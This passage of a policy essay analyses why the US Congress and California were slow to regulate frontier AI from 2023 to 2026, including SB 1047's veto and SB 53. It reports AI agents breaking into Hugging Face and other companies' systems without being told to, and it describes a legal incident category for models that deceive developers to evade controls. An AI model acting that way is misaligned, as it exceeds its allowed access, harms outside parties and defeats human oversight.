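But a citation count is a poor measure of how much new information a comment contains. If a developer described an unpublished safety test, it would give an agency information unavailable elsewhere but add nothing to its citation count, while a campaign group that cited ten published articles would score ten. The researchers did not examine what each citation was for, so they can't tell whether a source supported the claim beside it. It is also unclear why one of the paper's regressions lists 26 dockets rather than 40 for the same 2,664 comments. Perhaps the other 14 had no comments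 left after the exclusions.

Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. The researchers classified each paper by its status on the day the comment was submitted, and 43.5% of the preprints had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. All types of commenter relied on preprints to a similar degree after the regression controlled for differences between organisations. An agency that ignored preprints would miss much of the recent research on AI, and a legislature that did so would increase the lag in its evidence.

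More than half of the commenters whose citations could be checked in this way cited their own organisation's work at least once. A group of 38 commenters, including campaign groups and universities as well as companies, made 55% of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their counts show that universities had written 40% of the research papers they cited, and businesses 16%. However, preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own papers, compared with 38.5% for universities.

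All of this evidence went to agencies. An agency that makes a binding rule must by law consider the comments it receives, but a member of Congress may ignore any testimony or letter. Companies may also tell lawmakers things privately that they would not put in a public file. The study therefore shows what different groups are willing to document, but little about what legislators read.

### Two parties, two sets of research

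Committee reports and hearing documents record the research that legislators use. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 such documents and in 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. The data cover all subjects from 1995 to 2021.

Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides. This figure is partly low because many papers had just one citation and so could not be shared. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the citations at random while keeping the totals for each party and each paper the same. If party had made no difference, 12% to 13% of the papers would have been shared. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with an expected 59%. In a later analysis described by Northwestern University,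 6.7% of 191,244 papers were cited by both sides.

The parties cite different papers partly because they work on different subjects. But the gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with almost the same title. In one pair, on the minimum wage, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank cited 62 papers between them and shared one. The left-leaning think tank had looked mostly for research on who gains, and the right-leaning one for research on lost jobs, so each could reach its preferred conclusion without misreading a study. Something similar could easily happen with AI if one side reads about discrimination and the other about competition with China.

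Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Differences in trust in scientists may partly explain the gap. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, 96% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans.

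It is unclear how far this applies to AI. In a small survey by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, state legislators showed no such party gap over academics on specific AI questions. AI research may also reach Congress more often as preprints than older science did. Preprints made up less than 2% of the papers cited by only one party's committees in Furnas and colleagues' data, compared with 41.9% in the comments on AI. The two studies cover different subjects and years, but committee staff who are used to peer-reviewed work will have to judge many AI papers without the help of peer review.

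### Information, trust or staff

Congress has plenty of general material about AI. According to Wagstaff, the White House received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for views on its AI Action Plan. Nobody in a senator's office could read them all, and adding more would not help.

The shortage of staff to sort this material is the best supported of the three explanations. After the OTA closed, the committees that had depended on it invited fewer researchers, even though there were still researchers to invite. Offices wanted more than twice as many science fellows as they got. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, so committees have fewer chances to question experts in public.

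More staff would not solve the problem of trust. A fellow who works for a Democrat may find it hard to persuade a Republican, and the two lawmakers can hire advisers who read different papers. The OTA's board was split evenly between the parties to address this, but that did not protect the office from a new majority. The evidence on trust is less direct than the evidence on staff, because most of it comes from subjects other than AI and nobody has measured how much distrust slows AI bills.

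Lawmakers lack information mainly where developers hold it. A committee with good staff could probably learn most of what it needs for a bill on AI in hiring from published research and the people affected. But a bill on frontier AI would soon raise questions that only the developer can answer, and the staff would have to rely on the developer's goodwill or persuade the chair to issue a subpoena.

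## Case history: the United States Congress, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, members of Congress held dozens of hearings on AI, ran two long inquiries and then learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. By early December 2026, they had not passed a law regulating the developers of frontier AI. The order of events allows a rough test of whether missing information was the main obstacle, because if it was, Congress should have acted soon after it learned something important.

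### The Senate forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, began the first inquiry in mid-2023 with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That autumn they held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, report that senators also had off-the-record briefings, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate solely on AI. More than 150 experts contributed, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Group's Roadmap Is Call to Action on AI Innovation* (2024).

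The forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses (such as health care), elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, the most serious risks, and national security. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government had a role in regulating AI, and he said afterwards that everyone raised a hand. Like the local officials who told researchers they wanted AI regulated, the guests could agree on this without agreeing on a specific rule.

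The four senators published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) points out that the senators did not propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* reports that the senators asked committees to look further into how existing rules apply to AI and favoured a federal privacy law, but called for few explicit guardrails.

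The senators were much more specific about money than about rules. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. An Associated Press article published by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, reports the same sum over three years. Uncertainty alone can't explain why the senators named a sum but no rules, because nobody knew what $32 billion would achieve either. But Congress can change spending every year, and a rule would probably last longer, so they had some reason to be more careful about rules.

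Little of the roadmap became law. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, a permanent legal basis, but the full Senate never voted on it. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI was gave senators no obvious reason to hold back the bill, since it supported testing.

### The House task force

In 2024, House leaders set up their own inquiry, a task force of 12 members from each party, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, describe its purpose as setting out the regulatory standards and congressional actions that AI required. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and published a 273-page report on December 17, 2024.

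The report contained 89 recommendations. The task force advised Congress to proceed in small steps and to rely mostly on the agencies that already oversee each industry. It found only limited evidence for restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government keep monitoring their risks. On preemption, it recommended a study of the state and federal rules that already applied to AI.

Almost 18 months passed before Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft they later split into separate bills. In the meantime, Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene the task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. House Democrats then formed their own commission, which was to spend 2026 building policy expertise with companies, other interested groups and House committees, according to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's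 *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025).

Speaker Johnson would have had good reason to keep the task force going if he thought Congress needed to learn more before acting. He may have thought its report had completed the work, which would mean the House already had the information it had asked for.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, five months after the task force recommended a study of preemption, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Members did not vote on the ban separately, so the result doesn't measure support for it.

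Supporters said the ban would give Congress time to write one national law before companies had to comply with 50 different ones. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, later said that companies could not work under 50 separate state frameworks "and really survive", WYSO reported.

Opponents answered that the ban removed rules and put nothing in their place. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, told NPR he worried that a broad ban would lead to inaction. He had some grounds for this, because companies that face many different state laws have a reason to want a federal one, and a ten-year ban would have removed that reason. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press in December 2026 that state laws were increasing the pressure on Congress to act.

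The ban would also have made it harder to find out which rules work, because no state could have enforced an AI law for ten years. The House task force finished its report in less than a year, so Congress did not need ten years to gather information.

The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. By November, House Republican leaders were working on a new proposal, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

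*AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that Republicans failed to get a moratorium on state AI laws into the annual defence bill because it divided their own party. Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Everett that Congress should be doing something, but not a moratorium. Mike Rounds, who had helped to lead the Insight Forums, said states were passing laws because Congress was slow. President Trump then signed an order against state AI laws. Obernolte read it as a request for Congress to "get our act together" on preemption, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu reposted.

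Later proposals restricted the states less and offered more in return.

| Date | State rules affected | Federal rules in their place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Almost all state AI laws, for ten years | None | The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, 215–214 |
| June 2025 | AI laws of states seeking federal broadband grants, for five years | None | The compromise collapsed and the Senate removed the ban, 99–1 |
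| June 2026 | Rules on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renews the ban | Safety duties for frontier developers | No floor vote by mid-September |
| November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | Expanded safety duties | Trahan was still rewriting the bill |

The June 2026 draft would have left in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, Saxena reports. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling, according to ArcaMax. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but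 opposed its preemption of state laws. More evidence of danger would not have changed his position, because he already accepted the need to address those risks.

### September to December 2026

Congress had only a short session in September before the midterm elections. It began amid alarm over the summer's incidents and a departing Anthropic researcher's warning that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. On September 9 lawmakers released a flurry of proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new regulatory agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Around the same time Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Cruz hoped to gain support for a bill on nuclear and biological threats that AI could make possible.

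On September 15 a bipartisan group of ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to the leaders of both parties asking for immediate action on AI. They noted that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They added that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills on AI oversight, security and transparency, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports. Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, and the House left for its election recess a day early.

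Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to keep an AI "kill switch". A single senator can block such a request. Kennedy thought nothing else was feasible soon. He said Congress certainly could not pass an AI bill before the midterms, and probably could not in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress either (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

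The Democrats won both chambers on November 3. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two issues, that figure may include voters who were angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills but had no opinion on frontier AI.

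On November 19, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran started the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they chair. Eight of its 29 founding members are Republicans. The chairs plan to write and endorse bills, connect congressional offices with outside experts, and have developers and officials brief members soon after a serious incident. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) adds that the caucus will give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. The briefings could shorten the time between an incident and a proposal, but a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor.

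Some senators wanted a stronger body. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, both Democrats, had asked in September for a select committee, a special panel devoted to AI. Luján wrote that the problem was "not a lack of congressional interest" but that AI fell under too many committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the election, John Hickenlooper, another Democrat, pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create such a committee. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, favoured a joint committee, with members from both chambers.

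Current and incoming committee chairs were less keen. Cruz, then chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from it and other committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, according to WFTV. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who had not taken a public position on the idea. House Democrats will formally decide whether to have select committees in the rules they adopt in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

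A select committee could save time if it had the power to draft bills and send them to the floor. Luján's version would hold hearings, make recommendations and coordinate the work of existing committees. Without further powers, it would be another measure to study AI, and committee chairs who wanted to delay a bill could say they were waiting for its report.

### Did new information lead to action?

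Individual members seem to have responded to what they learned. Jim Himes, who said in 2023 that Congress did not understand AI well enough to regulate it, is a founding member of the new caucus. Lieu and Moran responded to the Hugging Face breach with their kill switch bill. Hawley, who in 2023 did not know what guardrails would mean in practice, opened an investigation into the breach.

Any member can introduce a bill, sign a letter or join a caucus, but party leaders decide what reaches the House floor, and the new information had little visible effect on those decisions. The ten members who wrote to Johnson in September asked him to bring forward bills that committees had already examined, not to open another inquiry.

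It is also unclear how much of the September alarm came from new information. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. But the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and the Insight Forums had been open to every senator. The researcher who left Anthropic probably did more to draw politicians' attention than to tell them anything they could not have learned earlier. This would fit the experiment by Schiff and Schiff, in which stories drew legislators' attention as effectively as expert information did. The break-ins by AI agents did provide new information, since they showed that agents could attack outside companies without being told to.

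Congress has often failed to pass measures to study AI. It did not enact the AI Safety Institute bill or the AI Accountability Act, which would only have ordered a study. Leaders have little floor time, and they may have thought that agencies could do the research without a new law. Even so, these failures make it hard to see ignorance as the main obstacle to legislation, because a Congress held back mainly by ignorance should be quick to pass study measures.

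Congress can respond quickly to new information when the parties already agree on what to do. In January 2026, soon after the chatbot Grok produced a wave of sexual deepfakes, the Senate passed without opposition the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Within weeks of a scandal in the autumn over Nvidia's links to China, Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. Republicans and Democrats had wanted to restrict chip sales to China long before the scandal.

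But agreement and plentiful evidence often go together, so these examples can't fully separate their effects. The parties may agree about fake images because the victims are easy to identify. Documented harm isn't enough by itself, though. AI-assisted fraud has many known victims, but a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud was still waiting for committee action in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

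### What the other causes explain

Uncertainty probably caused more of the delay in 2023 and 2024 than it did later. President Biden's administration had asked Congress to develop AI policies, so the White House was not blocking legislation, and senators from both parties ran the forums together. Few members had a detailed proposal to vote on. Control of Congress was split between the parties and an election was coming, which would have made a major law difficult to pass anyway. But it was reasonable for lawmakers to spend 2023 finding out what kind of law they might want.

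By the summer of 2026 lawmakers had detailed bills, and their disputes were mostly about things other than uncertainty about AI. Preemption is the clearest example. Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act together and have access to much the same evidence. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. She also wanted new audit and disclosure duties for developers that use AI to build new models, so preemption may not be his only objection. Still, they are two of the best-informed members of the House, and more briefings would probably not have settled their disagreement.

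What happens next depends most on President Trump's position. He has said that the government already has enough power over AI companies, and his administration has used some of it. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). He has also spoken in favour of kill switches, so he might sign a narrow bill. But congressional leaders have less reason to spend floor time on a broad bill if they expect him to veto it.

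The new majorities can't overcome his opposition by themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

Party division explains the lack of floor votes in late 2026 fairly well. Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves, and Democrats expected to have more power in January. But disagreement over AI does not strictly follow party lines. Republicans have helped write most of the leading bills, and Cruz said after the election that he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats disagree among themselves about whether AI companies should need a licence or a federal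 charter, and about who should pay when a system causes harm.

Disputes over committee jurisdiction slow bills down but have not stopped them. Obernolte and Trahan worked around these disputes by dividing their draft into separate bills, 11 of which cleared committee within two months of the draft's release. They would then have to recombine the bills. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

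Lobbying is the hardest cause of delay to assess, because spending shows what companies want but not whether they got it. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI rules, had raised over $100 million by late 2025. In 2026 the fund spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Other politicians may well have taken this as a warning. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* also reports that members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received campaign money from AI investors and executives.

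Yet lobbying does not easily explain why Congress failed to pass the milder proposals. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Companies could still delay these measures by insisting on preemption as a condition of their support. There is little public record of what companies asked for in private, which makes the influence of lobbying hard to measure.

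Uncertainty still explains part of the delay. Democrats choosing between licences, audits and liability have almost no evidence on which would reduce harm from frontier AI, since hardly any government has tried them for long. As a result, even people who want a bill find it harder to agree on one.

Johnson used uncertainty differently when he told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write rules for the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Lawmakers who postpone a law because they don't know enough can learn more and then act. Learning would not remove Johnson's objection, because developers will always know more about their own models than Congress does. The same objection would apply to aircraft and medicines, which Congress regulates through agencies that employ experts.

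January 2027 will offer a better test than any so far of whether uncertainty or House leadership has done more to delay AI legislation. Control of the House floor will pass from Johnson to Jeffries, while the evidence about AI will probably change little in the weeks around the handover. If the House then quickly passes a frontier AI bill, its previous leaders' choices were probably a bigger obstacle than missing information, even if Trump vetoes the bill. If the bills stall because Democrats can't agree on a remedy, uncertainty will look more important, though lobbying and rivalry between committees could produce the same result. A serious new incident in the first weeks of the year would spoil the comparison.

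## Case history: California's veto, expert report and later law

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because he thought it lacked evidence, and asked three experts for a report. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. If missing evidence was the real obstacle, the differences between the two bills should follow from the experts' findings.

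### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of those models. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. Before releasing the model or using it internally, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and keep records that would let others repeat the tests.

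Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that did something criminal with little human oversight. Other equally grave harms counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it already contained a version of the marginal-risk test that Bommasani and colleagues were asking for.

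The vetoed bill's strictest clause would have barred developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most of its other requirements would have produced information. Developers would have had to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and yearly outside audits, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of similar developers, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

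### The evidence on each side

Supporters of the bill could not cite a catastrophe caused by AI. The bill's findings said only that future AI "may also have the potential" to help create weapons of mass destruction. Transformer, which favoured the bill's approach, acknowledged that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a bioweapon. It also thought that setting specific danger thresholds in law was premature, because researchers knew too little about which capabilities to test for. SB 1047 mostly avoided that problem by letting each developer write its own protocol, but its release ban would have required a court to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk without any settled way of measuring it.

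Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists the AI company Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters. Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed it, arguing that it would hinder innovation. Their argument was also a prediction, because no US state had tried a law like it.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how fast AI's abilities are growing and where they are heading. He accepted that California might have to act alone, but only on the basis of "empirical evidence and science". He also noted that the US AI Safety Institute was already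 working on guidance about national security risks.

His other objections concerned the bill's scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. More evidence on small models might have helped with the first of these objections, but the second is mainly a disagreement about what a law should regulate.

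Newsom warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not estimate what the bill would cost them.

In a statement on the California Senate website, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. There had been time for this, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), had described the safeguards and the new state oversight body by April 2024. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's own call for mandatory safety protocols, because requiring them was the main thing the bill did.

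In his veto message, Newsom set no date for the new analysis and did not specify what finding would have persuaded him to sign. But on the day of the veto he named the people who would do the work, which is more than many politicians do when they ask for further study.

### The expert report

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that their work was to include a "science-based trajectory analysis". Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but the draft's reviewers included both Yoshua Bengio, who considers catastrophic risks serious, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate them. The group published the draft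 in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes much of its account of AI's abilities and risks from the International AI Safety Report. It adds historical cases, including tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, and briefer examples of regulation that worked well, such as seat belts. Some commenters objected that the cases were mostly policy successes and that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco companies had been.

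The part closest to a trajectory analysis is a two-page account of what had changed since the veto. Most of it comes from the developers themselves:

- In February 2025 OpenAI rated a new model's risk as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and acting without human oversight.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.
- In May 2025 Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

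The report also cites a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. It concludes that evidence for weapons risks and loss of control had grown, even in the three months since its own draft. But it does not project where capabilities are heading, so on a strict reading of his request, Newsom never got the trajectory analysis he had asked for. The report says experts disagree about whether progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that there is partial evidence for all three.

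The authors took no position on any particular bill. Their advice was mostly about how to get better evidence.

Major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release. The group wanted them to disclose more about training data, safety, security, pre-release testing and use after release. It thought this would cost little at first, because companies already produce much of this information internally. Since developers cannot find every problem, it also wanted outside assessors and a safe harbor for independent researchers.

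**Incident reporting.** Developers would have to report incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group advised starting with a small, clearly defined set of harms, because overly broad rules in other fields had made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Agencies would widen the list as they learned more. The group also warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it.

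**Whistleblowers.** Many existing laws protect only employees who report a violation of the law. A developer can do something dangerous that violates its own safety policy but isn't illegal, so the group suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report such actions too. Extending protection to contractors would make companies more accountable, but at some extra cost.

The group advised against thresholds based on computing power alone, which is a poor guide to risk, and was generally against thresholds based on a company's size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build an influential model. The group also said that whatever measure a legislature chose, someone should be able to update the threshold and replace the measure.

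### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener's next bill became law on September 29, 2025, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
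| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one that meets a duty of reasonable care | Write, publish and follow one, with no required level of safety |
| Dangerous models | No release or internal use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
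| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in most cases only if harm has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million |
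| Updating the thresholds | A state agency, with the approval of a new board | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's technology department |

A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Such a fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

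SB 53 kept SB 1047's central idea of making developers write down their safety commitments and follow them. Each large developer must describe how it sets the capability thresholds that signal a possible catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches one. This resembles a trigger clause, except that the company chooses the trigger, so a company that sets its thresholds high may never have to act on them.

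SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

### What came from the report and what from bargaining

*SB 53* (2025), a July bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, credits the expert report with several additions to the bill. Developers would have to disclose when a model crossed their capability thresholds. They would undergo yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The bill's findings repeat the report's language on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting.

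By September, legislators had changed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). They had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. The committee names only business and technology groups as opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, and does not record which group asked for which change. Anthropic supported the bill.

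At least two of these changes went against the experts' advice. Outside assessment was one of the group's main recommendations, but the final law does not require it. The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, although the group had stressed that thresholds must be easy to change. It is less clear whether the revenue threshold went against the advice, because the group disliked thresholds based on company size but accepted that one might suit a law meant to spare start-ups.

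In the case of incident reporting, it is difficult to tell whether evidence or bargaining shaped the bill. The group recommended a narrow definition at first, and the legislature adopted one, but the committee attributes the narrowing to the bill's opponents. The recommendation and the opposition may both have had an influence. Not every change favoured industry. Between July and September, legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

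SB 53 kept two features that Newsom had objected to in SB 1047. It covers only very large models and takes no account of whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. Legislators also added the revenue threshold, which made the law depend more on size than the vetoed bill did. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that those objections had not been decisive. SB 53's lower cost to companies probably mattered more.

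### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but little of what it has produced is public. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to give legislators an anonymised summary of incidents until January 1, 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. The public documents are hard to attribute to the law because the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks. A company can also meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in the technical document it releases with a model.

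SB 53's incident rules may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. There were no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The remaining category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

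The July 2025 draft would have been more likely to cover the breach, because it counted any loss of control that damaged property or financial interests. SB 1047 would also have come closer to covering it, since it counted a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. So a cut made to satisfy opponents may have left the state without a report on the kind of event legislators most needed to understand.

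In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on outside assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI systems, and AB 1405 as a register of AI auditors. Neither original version would have required frontier developers to undergo audits. The bills could still make such a requirement easier to adopt later, because a shortage of auditors was one reason for putting off the audits in SB 53.

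### What the year's delay brought

Between the two bills, California lawmakers learned that frontier models had become more capable and that their developers were more worried about them. They could have learned this without the veto, since developers released most of the information on their own schedule and SB 1047 would have required some of them to publish more. The experts, who came from both sides of the dispute, collected the information in one report and lent it their authority.

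California gave up roughly a year of mandatory incident reports and published protocols. That loss was probably modest, since the leading companies already published something similar and no known event in 2025 met SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Legislators could not have counted on that in advance. The more lasting loss is that the later law includes no audits, no shutdown duty and no power to stop a release.

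The law became weaker as evidence of danger grew, the opposite of what we would expect if evidence had driven the changes. One defence is that the evidence was strong enough to justify disclosure duties but too uncertain to justify a release ban, which fits the view that stricter rules need stronger proof. That would explain why legislators dropped the ban, but not why they dropped audits, which the experts had favoured and which would have produced evidence.

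The legislature could very probably have passed something like SB 53 in 2024. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that SB 53 passed 45 to 7 and 29 to 8. SB 53, the weaker bill, drew fewer votes against but no more in favour. None of its main duties depended on a discovery made in 2025.

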